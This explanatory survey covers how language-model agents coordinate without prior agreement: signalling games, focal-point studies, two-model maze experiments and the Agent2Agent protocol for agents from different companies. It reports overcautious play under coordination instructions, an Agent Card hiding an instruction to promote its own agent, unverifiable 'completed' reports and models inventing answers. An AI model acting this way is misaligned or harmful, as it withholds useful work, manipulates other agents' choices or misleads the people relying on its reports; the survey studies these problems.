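### When Bob cannot see what Alice did

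In Cat and Dog, Bob can always see Alice's action but has to work out what it means. The permuted version of Ad-Hoc Conventions also hides the action from him. In each of ten rounds, Alice knows which of two levers is correct and presses one of two buttons. One button shows Bob a square and the other a circle, but Alice never sees the shape, and neither player knows which button produces which. Like the warehouse robot, Bob sees only an effect of his partner's action, but he learns after each round which lever was correct.

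That feedback makes the game solvable. In Gemini's program, Alice always presses the same button for the blue lever. Bob declines to guess in the first round, learns which lever was correct, and from then on knows what each shape stands for. This earns 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points, compared with 50 if Alice reveals the correct lever every time.

Two copies of Grok, playing as text agents, averaged 95.8 points when Bob could see which signal Alice chose and 82.0 when he could not. GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 and 77.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hiding Alice's choice made the task somewhat harder, but both models still scored much higher than they would have by revealing the lever each time.

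Programs from different models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 25.5 points together when Bob could see Alice's signal and 51.2 when he could not see her button. This is probably because many programs in the visible version used a fixed convention from the start and never checked whether it worked. Grok's program paired the square with the blue lever because both came first in the prompt, while Gemini's paired the circle with blue by alphabetical order. Together, these two programs would guess wrong in all ten rounds and score −100. With the buttons hidden, no convention could work in the first round, so Bob's program had to learn from the results. The comparison is tentative because scores varied a lot between models, but misreading a visible action can evidently do more harm than not seeing it.

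### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Their handwritten version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To test for this, the agent checks whether it could replace its signalling convention with an equivalent one and whether the two players could swap roles.

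With these instructions, text agents began to remove the wall consistently in Cat and Dog. In a later test with Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, the instructions raised the average over all 16 pairings from 3.3 to 5.0. Examples of good play in three other games raised it only to 4.3, though each pairing played just five games.

Across all nine games, the instructions reduced the failure rate in six games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. They raised average scores in only five games for Grok and three for GPT-5.2, because they made the models too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, both models revealed the lever in every round and scored 50, down from 95.8 for Grok and 82.7 for GPT-5.2. In Brittle Bridge, the instructions prevented the collapses that had lost Grok 1,000 points each, but its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first.

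Code agents gained less. Their score with other models' programs rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog but fell from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, probably because the instructions discouraged them from using the labels that had worked.

The researchers then automated the search for better wording. A language model proposed changes, and the search kept those that helped Grok's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The result was a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that would still be reasonable if the agent's partner interpreted the situation in any of several plausible ways. It helped Grok more than the handwritten version, even when Grok played as a text agent, and brought modest gains when different models' programs played together. Neither version improved the scores of text agents in a small version of Hanabi.

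### Are shared instructions a form of prior coordination?

Ad hoc teamwork assumes that agents have not coordinated before they meet, and a text that every developer has agreed to use seems to violate that assumption. Zero-shot coordination allows such a text if it is not specific to one game. Treutlein and colleagues similarly let designers agree on the general ideas behind a learning algorithm but not on its code or random seeds. By this standard, developers may agree to avoid arbitrary conventions but may not agree on a particular one, such as a light meaning "cat".

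For a company that can't control what other developers do, it matters more whether the instructions help when only its own agent has them. They should help in Cat and Dog. If only Alice has them, she removes the wall, and any Bob that can name the animal in front of him will earn the pair 5 points. If only Bob has them, he takes half a point instead of guessing, which would average zero if the two conventions were equally likely.

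In the lever game, by contrast, an agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing unless its partner pulls it too. So the instructions would work only if both developers had adopted them, and ad hoc teamwork does not allow that assumption. Hayler and colleagues gave the instructions to both players, so their results do not show how much a player could gain if its partner did not have them.

This kind of agreement also assumes that both agents recognise that they are in the same situation. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* questions whether independent agents would have such common knowledge. In Hayler and colleagues' tests, just translating the rules of Cat and Dog into German changed what some models did. Qwen3-14B, for example, ended the game more often as Alice when the rules were in German.

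### Focal points in Amsterdam and Nottingham

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions whose options have familiar names. The questions come from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants in each city answered 14 questions. In one, participants choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

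Participants answered under three instructions: simply pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner who was trying to match them. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. The study covers more than 20 models, but the main analysis uses seven with public weights: three Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-oss models from OpenAI.

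The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen answers to a question are the same. Aharon and colleagues multiply it by the number of options, so that random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives the averages for people and for two groups of models. For the last two columns, the researchers also told the models to answer as a person from the city, or to expect a partner from there.

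| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, city prompt | Qwen, city prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
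| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People scored much higher when they were trying to match somebody, whereas the models' scores changed little. The models' large lead under "pick" therefore reflects their similarity to each other more than any skill at anticipating a partner. People have different tastes, so their answers vary when nobody asks them to match.

Each model column also combines closely related models. When Aharon and colleagues combined all seven, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". Agents from different developers that meet each other are more like this mixed group than like a group of Llama models.

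Some of the models' agreement may come from a preference for the first option listed. If the three orders put three different options first, a model that always chose the first would score about 1.6 on a five-option question, regardless of what the options meant. GPT-oss-120B often argued at length and then chose the first option. Letting it reason for longer did not improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. Choosing the first option works only if both agents see the same list in the same order.

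### Standing out to whom?

On the question about days and times, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models mostly split between two answers, but with the city prompt they nearly all chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5.

The options in another question were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people chose Florida, perhaps because it is a famous holiday destination. The models tended to choose the first option listed. When the prompt told them to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. With that prompt, they scored 2.86 when trying to match, about the same as people's 2.88, but they would rarely have matched a person.

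The models sometimes chose options for reasons that few people would think of. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, while people trying to match a partner mostly chose 2000. In a choice of prizes, people trying to match picked money and scored 4.33, while the models most often picked chocolate and scored 2.71.

These differences matter when people and models have to match each other. Replacing half of a human group's answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B lowered the index under "coordinate" by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam. With the city prompt, the drop was 0.49 in Nottingham and 0.09 in Amsterdam.

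Aharon and colleagues also tested a bargaining game in which two players separately decide who should get each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss and a person together earned 60.8 points on average, compared with 51.5 for two people. A simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player earned 65.6 in the model's place. The model did well, but distance gives this game an obvious focal point.

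In a further test, the models used maps from 65 searches for missing hikers to predict where each hiker was found. Prompting them to consider landmarks and likely routes reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. The reduction was larger, at 170 metres out of 2,580, in the cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had been found near a prominent feature. But GPT-5.5 made this judgement after seeing where the hiker was found, so a rescue team would not know in advance which cases these were.

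### Why one study sees success and the other failure

In both studies, more reasoning did not reliably help, models without a good basis for choosing often relied on the order of a list, and a few extra sentences in the prompt could make a large difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. On a question with five options, Llama's Nottingham score of 2.50 means that two answers match half the time. This looks good when Aharon and colleagues compare it with people, who match about 44% of the time. But in Cat and Dog, a pair that understood each other half the time would average zero points from signalling, when it could have taken a guaranteed 5.

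The questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham have no safe option that avoids the risk of a mismatch, which earns nothing, so an agent should always choose the answer most likely to match its partner's. This is why the two studies' prompts give nearly opposite advice. The city prompt supplies a shared background and encourages the models to use it, while the coordination-friendly definitions discourage them from relying on background that a partner might not share.

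An agent meeting another company's system would need to know which kind of situation it was in. That depends on how bad a mismatch would be, which is defined exactly in a game, and on how likely the partner is to have the same idea. GPT-5.2 misjudged this even when paired with a copy of itself, in a game where one sentence from Alice to Bob would have been enough for them to coordinate.

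## Language models that talk without an agreed protocol

In Cat and Dog, one sentence between the players would have been enough, because both knew the rules and only had to agree on what the light meant. *The Collaboration Gap*, by Tim Davidson and colleagues at EPFL and Microsoft Research, tested a harder case in 2025. Two language models could write to each other freely, but each saw only half of the problem, and nobody had told them how to describe it. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse in pairs than alone.

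### Two halves of a maze

The problem is a maze on a six-by-six grid. About 30% of the cells are walls, and the shortest route from start to goal averages seven to nine steps. Each agent gets a map with question marks over about half the cells. The two maps together show the whole maze, and almost every cell apart from the start and the goal is visible on only one of them. The agents move one step at a time, and both must agree to each step. The instructions specify a phrase for announcing that they have reached the goal, but the agents can describe cells and moves however they like.

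The maps do not change as the agents move, so the conversation is their only record of where they are. They receive no reward signal, and if they agree to step into a wall, they have to notice the mistake themselves. Each agent knows what its partner has done, because every step needs both agents' consent, but it cannot see its partner's map.

Davidson and colleagues tested models on the maze in four conditions: alone with the full map, alone with both half-maps, paired with a copy of themselves, and paired with a different model. The condition with both half-maps shows how much of the difficulty comes from combining them rather than from working with a partner. Each model made 100 attempts in each solo condition and 100 with a copy, and each mixed pair made at least 50. Conversations could last up to 50 turns.

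GPT-4.1 read each conversation and extracted the route that the agents had agreed on. Software then checked the route against the real maze under many ways of numbering the cells and kept the most favourable result, so a pair lost nothing by using an unusual system consistently. The main score is:

(a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75 without solving the maze. The researchers therefore also reported how often each pair reached the goal.

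### Row first or column first

In one failed conversation, two copies of xAI's Grok 3 ordered coordinates differently. The first agent wrote the row first without saying so, and the second read the first number as the column. They appeared to agree about the map because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same cells in either order.

The first agent's map showed an open cell in row 1, column 2, so it reported that (1,2) was open. The second agent took this to mean column 1, row 2, the cell below the start, where its own map showed a wall. Both maps were correct, but the agents were talking about different cells. The first agent added to the confusion by also reporting (2,1) as open, although its map hid that cell.

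The contradiction was a clue, but it looked the same as a misreading of the map, and language models make those mistakes too. If the second agent's map had hidden the cell below the start, there would have been no clue, and the agents could have agreed to move to (1,2) while each meant a different cell.

An agent can prevent this by explaining its coordinates at the start. GPT-5 did so in one run, writing that it would use "r1c1" for the top-left cell, but the grading software did not recognise the notation and marked the run as a failure. Davidson and colleagues attribute GPT-5's few failures on the standard maze to this grading problem, so its real success rate with a copy of itself was higher than the 97% they recorded.

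### Results for pairs of models

With the full map, about half the models solved the maze almost perfectly. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger one. GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, and the distilled GPT-5 nano scored 0.38.

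The table shows scores for several mixed pairs, with the share of mazes solved in brackets.

| First model and second model | First model with a copy | Second model with a copy | Together, first model opens | Together, second model opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 (82%) | 0.76 (64%) | 0.88 (78%) | 0.83 (72%) |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.90 (82%) | 0.55 (23%) | 0.82 (69%) | 0.66 (49%) |
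| Grok 3 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 (82%) | 0.48 (23%) | 0.90 (82%) | 0.76 (57%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 (64%) | 0.48 (23%) | 0.86 (75%) | 0.68 (54%) |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.88 (66%) | 0.39 (1%) | 0.77 (52%) | 0.62 (31%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.39 (1%) | 0.36 (4%) | 0.28 (7%) | 0.32 (10%) |

A model can do better with a different partner than with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did much better with Grok 3 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this difference comes from the grading, because two copies of Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the software counted as failure. The copies also got stuck in loops, asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on.

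In the last row, the two weak models scored lower together than with copies of themselves but solved a slightly larger share of mazes. This can happen because the main score gives credit for partial progress.

Grok 3 mini's success came partly from challenging its partner's mistakes. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a legal move and suggested going back. Grok 3 mini went over the relevant part of the map again and asked whether Gemini agreed, and Gemini corrected itself. Disagreements occurred in about half of the conversations analysed, and less often between copies of the same model than between different models.

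Most of the strongest models are missing from these comparisons between companies. GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 worked only with models from their own developers.

### The opening message

In each of the first five rows of the table, the pair did better when the model that scored higher with a copy of itself spoke first. The difference is small for Grok 3 mini paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash and could be due to chance, but for Grok 3 mini paired with GPT-4.1 it is 20 percentage points in the share of mazes solved.

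The opening messages suggest why. When o3 started the conversation, it explained its coordinates, gave its starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed a next step. When GPT-4.1 mini started, it explained what the map symbols meant but gave no coordinate system. If its partner was o3, o3 partly copied this style. It still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and planned only the next few moves.

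Davidson and colleagues tested the effect of the opening messages. They took conversations that o3 had started with a weaker model, kept the first two, four, six or eight messages, and gave o3's side to a copy of the weaker model. A single message from o3 improved results substantially for both GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. That message could not have revealed the route, because o3 had seen only half the maze. When two weak models started and o3 took over later, o3 helped less the longer they had talked.

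If its agent speaks first, a company could use this by paying for a strong model to write only the first message. A standard paragraph about coordinates might work as well instead, but the researchers did not test that.

### Grounding

Grounding is making sure both sides mean the same thing. In the maze, the agents first have to ground their coordinates, their current position and the contents of the map, and then each move they propose.

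To measure it, Davidson and colleagues had language models label about 2,600 conversations from 53 pairings. Each agent earned a point for establishing the start and goal with its partner, another for sharing its map and a third for trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points if it merged the maps at the beginning, or one if it merged them gradually. Across the 53 pairings, this score correlated with success in the maze at 0.69.

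Grounding also affected whether planning helped. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.47 for pairs that worked out the route as they went. But in the researchers' statistical model, planning ahead added about 0.24 points for agents that had done all of the grounding and nothing for agents that had done none. This makes sense because an agent that knows only half the map has to guess the rest when it plans a whole route.

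Some of the correlation may exist because stronger models are better at both grounding and mazes. The researchers adjusted for strength, but only by sorting the models into three groups. The test with o3's opening message is better evidence, because the weaker model still did everything after that message.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2025?

In 2025, GPT-5 almost closed the gap on the six-by-six maze, so a stronger model has little room to improve on it. Later studies used other tasks or smaller models.

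In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 tasks, including mazes, family trees and timetables, in which each agent held part of the information. Two copies of the same model working together scored on average 28% lower than one agent with all the information. A single agent that received the two parts separately kept 93% to 99% of its score, depending on the type of task, so combining the parts was not the main problem.

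The loss was smaller for more capable models. On timetabling and similar puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone. Both still made elementary mistakes in mazes. Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it listed walls from its own map. Its partner corrected the coordinates but not the list, so the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist. In a conversation between two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one proposed a single step, and three messages later the other announced that the game was over.

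Sun and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, with three much stronger ones. Averaged over all tasks, the order of speaking mattered much less than in the 2025 study:

| Partner of GPT-4.1 nano | Score when the partner opens | Score when GPT-4.1 nano opens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| GPT-5 | 0.706 | 0.756 |

The pair that included GPT-5 did better when the weaker model opened. A strong opening may matter most in tasks like the maze, where the agents have to choose a coordinate system before they can share anything useful. Many other tasks give both agents names to use from the start.

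How well two agents work together also depends on the kind of information they have to share. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model planned a menu when each knew only some of the ingredients and the guests' preferences. When this information came as numbers, GPT-5.1 earned 95.6% of the maximum score in a pair and 96.7% as a single agent with all the information. GPT-4.1 mini earned 12.1% in a pair and 94.6% alone. When the preferences came as incomplete descriptions in ordinary language, GPT-5.1 earned 56.0% in a pair and 90.7% alone. GPT-5.1 thus did almost as well in a pair as alone when one agent could copy facts exactly to the other, but much worse when the agents had to interpret descriptions.

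Newer small models still struggle to solve the original maze together. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, tested pairs of GPT-5.4 nano in a version where the agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds and the last speaker chooses the move. A single copy with the full map solved over 85% of the mazes, but two copies exchanging free text solved almost none.

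Allowing more turns may not help. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave each player 128 tokens, or word fragments, divided over 2 to 16 turns. Extra turns should not hurt, because players can spread the same message over several turns, and they might help by allowing questions. But in most games, results stayed flat or got worse. In a game where one player describes a photograph and the other has to find it among six, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of 16 available turns on average, guessing when it could have asked more questions.

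The gap has therefore narrowed for strong models working with copies of themselves, at least when they can state the facts exactly. Evidence is missing on whether it has narrowed for strong models from different companies working together. Sun and colleagues paired each strong model with only one different model, GPT-4.1 nano, while Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues paired models only with copies of themselves. None of these studies includes the flagship models of late 2026.

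### Could a fixed protocol do better?

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that fixed protocols, such as the Agent2Agent standard for messages between companies' agents, can cover open settings. New kinds of agents appear too quickly for anyone to define a protocol for every situation in advance, and even if someone did, nobody could force agents belonging to different parties to follow it.

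The objection about coverage is convincing only for a protocol that tries to specify everything. A rule that the row comes first and that counting starts at the top left would work for any grid. Sun and colleagues tried even more general rules, which required agents to give a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and check the answer again before accepting it. With all four rules in both agents' prompts, pairs of copies recovered about 38% of what they had lost by working together, and needed 15.9 turns instead of 18.2. So a few rules that mention no particular task can help a lot, though most of the loss remained.

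A much stricter protocol also beat free conversation in Shi and colleagues' maze. Each agent could send only a probability for each possible next move. The raw probabilities were often no more useful than naming a move, because the models were badly calibrated. Moves they gave a 70% chance of being correct, for example, were not correct 70% of the time. The researchers trained a small network on 100 practice mazes to correct the probabilities. This at least doubled the success rate and worked far better than free text.

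This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct move in these mazes is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a simple rule did about as well as the trained network. The rule replaced any preference for moving up or left with an even choice between down and right. The network also needs practice mazes with known answers, which agents that have just met on a new task would not have.

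The objection about enforcement depends on who controls the place where the agents meet. The drop-in soccer league could keep robots off the pitch until they sent complete messages, and a company that runs an online marketplace could refuse badly formatted messages. Neither can ensure that the contents are accurate, and some soccer robots did report the wrong position. Free conversation has the same weakness, because an agent can ask its partner to explain its coordinates but cannot make it answer.

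### What a conversation can and cannot reveal

ATPO cannot tell whether the warehouse robot's partner is restocking or setting goods aside for an order if both jobs fill the shelf equally often. With a radio link, the robot could ask its partner which job it was doing. It could also learn what is in the next aisle and tell the partner what it plans to do.

It would still have to make sure both robots number the aisles the same way and trust answers about places it cannot see. B-Human's soccer robot could compare its teammates' reports with its own view of the ball. In the maze, the two maps hardly overlap, so an agent that invents an open cell may mislead its partner without either noticing. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* shows how harmful this can be.

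In a 2026 study, agents that talked to each other while doing physical tasks got in each other's way less but completed fewer tasks, because they planned around things a language model had made up.

The maze also avoids a problem the warehouse would have, because a step in the maze counts only after both agents have agreed to it. In the warehouse, a partner behind the shelving could promise to restock and then do something else, and the robot would find out only if the shelf stayed empty.

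## Company agents connected by the Agent2Agent protocol

The language models in the maze had to work out for themselves how to exchange information, but companies can connect their agents with a ready-made system, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google released it in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026. A2A connects agents to each other, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, such as a company's database.

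### One task from start to finish

Suppose the warehouse's owner has an agent that arranges transport, and a haulage firm offers an agent that plans and books deliveries. The warehouse's agent needs twelve pallets moved to a shop by Friday. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out what happens at each step.

First, the warehouse's agent has to find the haulier's. It can look for a file at a fixed location on the haulier's website or search a catalogue of agents, or its owner can enter the address in advance. There is no standard catalogue, as Ghumare points out, so a company that wants its agent to find unfamiliar hauliers must build or buy an index.

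The file, called an Agent Card, must give the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts requests, the optional features it supports, the formats it can receive and return, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, keywords and a description in ordinary language, often with sample requests. The haulier's card might list "book a lorry" with the example "Move six pallets from Hull to York on Tuesday".

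The card also lists the ways a caller can prove its identity, such as a key or a login. The warehouse's agent has to get its credentials outside the protocol, for instance when the two companies open an account. It then attaches them to every request, and the haulier's system must check them each time. The warehouse's agent should also check the security certificate of the haulier's server. Once it has logged in, the agent may be able to fetch a fuller card with skills that the public one leaves out.

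Next, the warehouse's agent sends a message, which can contain text, files or structured data. The haulier's agent can answer a simple question directly. For a longer job, it creates a task with an identifier and a state. A task normally goes from "submitted" to "working" to "completed", but it can also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". If the message doesn't say when the pallets will be ready, the haulier's agent can change the state to "input required" and ask. Another state signals that the haulier's agent needs authorisation to continue. If the warehouse's agent is working for a third agent, it can pass the authorisation request on to that agent.

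The warehouse's agent can follow the task by checking its state from time to time, keeping a connection open for live updates, or giving an address to which the haulier's agent sends notifications. The result, such as a booking confirmation, arrives as an artifact, the protocol's term for a task's output. Developers should not put results in ordinary messages, because a caller that loses its connection may miss some messages, and the haulier's agent chooses which ones to keep in the task's history. A warning that the lorry will be late could be lost if it were sent only as a status message.

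### What the calling agent can see

The A2A specification sets out a principle called opaque execution. Agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations", though they may share them.

| What the warehouse's agent might want to know | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| What the haulier's agent can do | The Agent Card, which the haulier writes |
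| How the task is going | A state, such as "working", and sometimes a message |
| What the task produced | Artifacts, such as a booking confirmation |
| Which model, instructions, memory and tools the agent uses | Nothing, unless the haulier shares it |
| Which steps the agent took and which other agents it called | Nothing, unless the agent reports them |
| Whether the lorry arrived | Only what the agent reports |

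The fourth row describes hidden internals and the fifth describes hidden actions. Opaque execution concerns internals, but A2A also leaves most actions hidden, because a task's history records messages and not the work between them. A company could reveal either without the other. For example, the haulier could let customers read a log of every booking its agent makes while keeping the model and instructions secret, or it could publish the agent's entire code and keep the bookings private.

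The warehouse's agent sees the actions directed at it, which are the messages and artifacts it receives. It cannot see the haulier's agent search for a driver or hand the job to a subcontractor, though it may learn of the effects later, when a lorry arrives or doesn't. The warehouse robot is in a similar position once it has a radio link.

Hidden internals can cause trouble even when a partner reports honestly. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant built by the cloud data company Eon. Buzz uses A2A to pass questions to Eon agents that run as separate services, and customers can connect their own agents. One remote agent kept a growing history of each conversation until the history was too long for its model to read at once. Conversations worked for twenty minutes and then began to fail, in a way that looked like a fault in Buzz. The protocol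 has no standard way for an agent to signal that its memory is full, so Eon's developers made Buzz start a new conversation with the remote agent by changing an identifier.

Companies seem likely to keep these internals private. In December 2026, OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA published Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter supporting standards that let customers use the same documents, instructions and skills with different companies' agents. The signatories accept that conversation histories, memories and other internal states may stay within one agent or platform. They name MCP as one of the foundations but do not mention A2A, probably because their concern is customers who switch or combine agents, rather than agents that give each other work. They also don't discuss whether customers or other companies' agents should be able to see a record of what an agent did.

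### Declared support and measured use

The number of organisations supporting A2A grew from more than 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). They include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. The announcement does not define support, so the figure may include companies whose agents have never exchanged a task with another firm's. It reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but gives no number of deployments or tasks. Google, Microsoft and AWS have also built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it easier to use but is not evidence of how many customers use it.

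The clearest named example of companies connecting their agents through A2A is on phones. In August, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced the project's move to the foundation and reported that Huawei had made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call. The foundation gives no usage figures for this.

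An independent study, *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), searched 36.1 million internet domains for public agents and found 310 valid Agent Cards, or about one per 116,000 domains. This understates how many agents use A2A, because companies that have already agreed to work together can exchange addresses privately, and a search of main domains may miss agents hosted elsewhere on a company's site. The study also counted only cards with all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which may have excluded agents still using the older format. Eon, for example, was still on version 0.3 in August 2026.

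Neither the search nor the count of supporters shows how much work passes between companies through A2A. But the search suggests that an agent looking for a randomly chosen company's public card will nearly always find nothing.

### The same field with two meanings

Two agents can follow A2A perfectly and still misunderstand each other, because the protocol does not try to cover every situation in advance and leaves the content of messages almost entirely open. For example, two agents that exchanged their halves of a maze over A2A could mix up rows and columns, as the copies of Grok 3 did.

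*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) gives the example of a request that mentions Springfield, which could refer to several places. The software receives and reads the request without error, but the destination is still unclear. A2A lets the receiving agent ask which Springfield the caller means, but this works only if the receiver notices the ambiguity. If the haulier's form has a field called "delivery date", the warehouse's agent may enter the day the pallets should arrive, while the haulier's agent reads it as the day they should leave. Any valid date fits both readings, so neither agent has a reason to ask.

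Such a misunderstanding can arise even within one company. At Eon, "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no dedicated field for that person's identity, so Eon's developers put it in the conversation identifier, and Buzz's partner reads it from there. Schifter warns that this works because Eon controls both ends. The specification advises against sending one's own identifier without knowing how the other side will process it.

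Schifter also chooses between the two protocols by asking who decides what the data means. A database connected through MCP returns rows, and the calling agent interprets them. An agent reached through A2A decides which tables to combine and how to define what it counts. The caller gets a finished answer and may never see the definitions used to produce it.

Developers can add fields to A2A through extensions, but there is no central place to look up what another company's extension means. Separately deployed agents disagreed about the structure of such data so often that Eon's software now discards anything malformed and shows the plain text answer instead. There is also no agreed vocabulary for skills, and *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming agents, leaves open who would maintain one. A Cisco engineer quoted in the Linux Foundation announcement calls A2A the "syntactic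 layer" of communication between agents and considers richer semantics future work.

### Agent Cards that nobody has checked

In the ad hoc teamwork experiments, the agent's own designer usually supplied or trained the models in its library. An Agent Card is also prior knowledge about a partner, but the partner's owner wrote it and may have a reason to exaggerate. The text can affect which agent gets the work. At Eon, the software turns each card's skills and examples into the description that Buzz's model reads when it chooses an agent.

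A caller can easily test a few of a card's claims. If the card lists live updates, the caller will find out with its first request whether they work. A claim that the haulier finds the cheapest route is much harder to check, even after the job is done.

A company can sign its card cryptographically so that callers can confirm it is unaltered and comes from the holder of a particular key. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims. Two people read all 310 cards in their collection and, after discussing ten disagreements, judged 282 to be benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, included an instruction to make that agent the top recommendation. The two readers judged only the text, and nobody tested whether the agents could do what their cards claimed.

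The researchers then asked nine language models to classify the same cards. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human readers. It flagged 25 of the 28 questionable cards, but also 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also nearly half of the harmless cards, so a company that relied on it would turn away many honest partners. Such a filter can catch boasting and hidden instructions, but would probably miss a modest, well-written lie.

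*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that every claimed capability come with a signed credential that other agents can verify. This would help if the issuer had tested the agent. Otherwise, other agents would just have to trust the issuer instead of the haulier. When Google donated A2A, it still listed agent identity, delegated authority and reputation among the topics for further standards.

### "Completed" is the remote agent's own report

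The state "completed" means that the task finished successfully, but the remote agent sets it, and the core protocol does not require any evidence. Eon had this problem with ordinary questions about data. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" did not let the reader find out which tables the agent had used, how recent they were or what it had counted as success, and Buzz then repeated the number as fact.

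Eon's developers wrote an extension that attaches this background to the answer, including the exact database query, the sources and their age, and any caveats. The extension lets readers inspect the query and makes honest mistakes much easier to find. It also reveals some of the agent's actions without revealing its model or reasoning. It is weaker protection against dishonesty, because the same agent produces both the answer and the evidence. A suspicious customer would need access to the data to rerun the query.

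Reports can also disappear on the way. When one of Buzz's partners failed, Buzz often received an event with an error message but no content, and the software dropped the event before it reached Buzz's model. With no sign of the failure, the model made up an answer from the information it already had. Eon's developers now turn every error into text. At first, this led Buzz to cite one old error in every later reply, until the developers instructed it to try the other agent again.

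This is one company's account, and Eon built most of the agents on both sides. Its developers could read the code at each end and still had to write about 400 lines of extra software to make A2A reliable. Two firms that cannot see each other's systems would probably find the same faults harder to trace. Even so, Schifter would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can connect agents that Eon's developers have never seen, and Eon doesn't have to write new code for them.

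Unlike Buzz's users, the haulier's customer can check the report against something outside the protocol, since the warehouse's own staff will know whether a lorry came. A company that buys market research from another firm's agent may have no such check, particularly if the agent can profit from cutting corners.

### Which agents still have no shared protocol

Two agents that both support A2A share a message format. They can find each other's addresses, exchange requests and files, ask for missing details, and recognise when a task has ended. Without the protocol, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pair of companies. The agents or their owners still have to decide what the words and numbers in a request mean.

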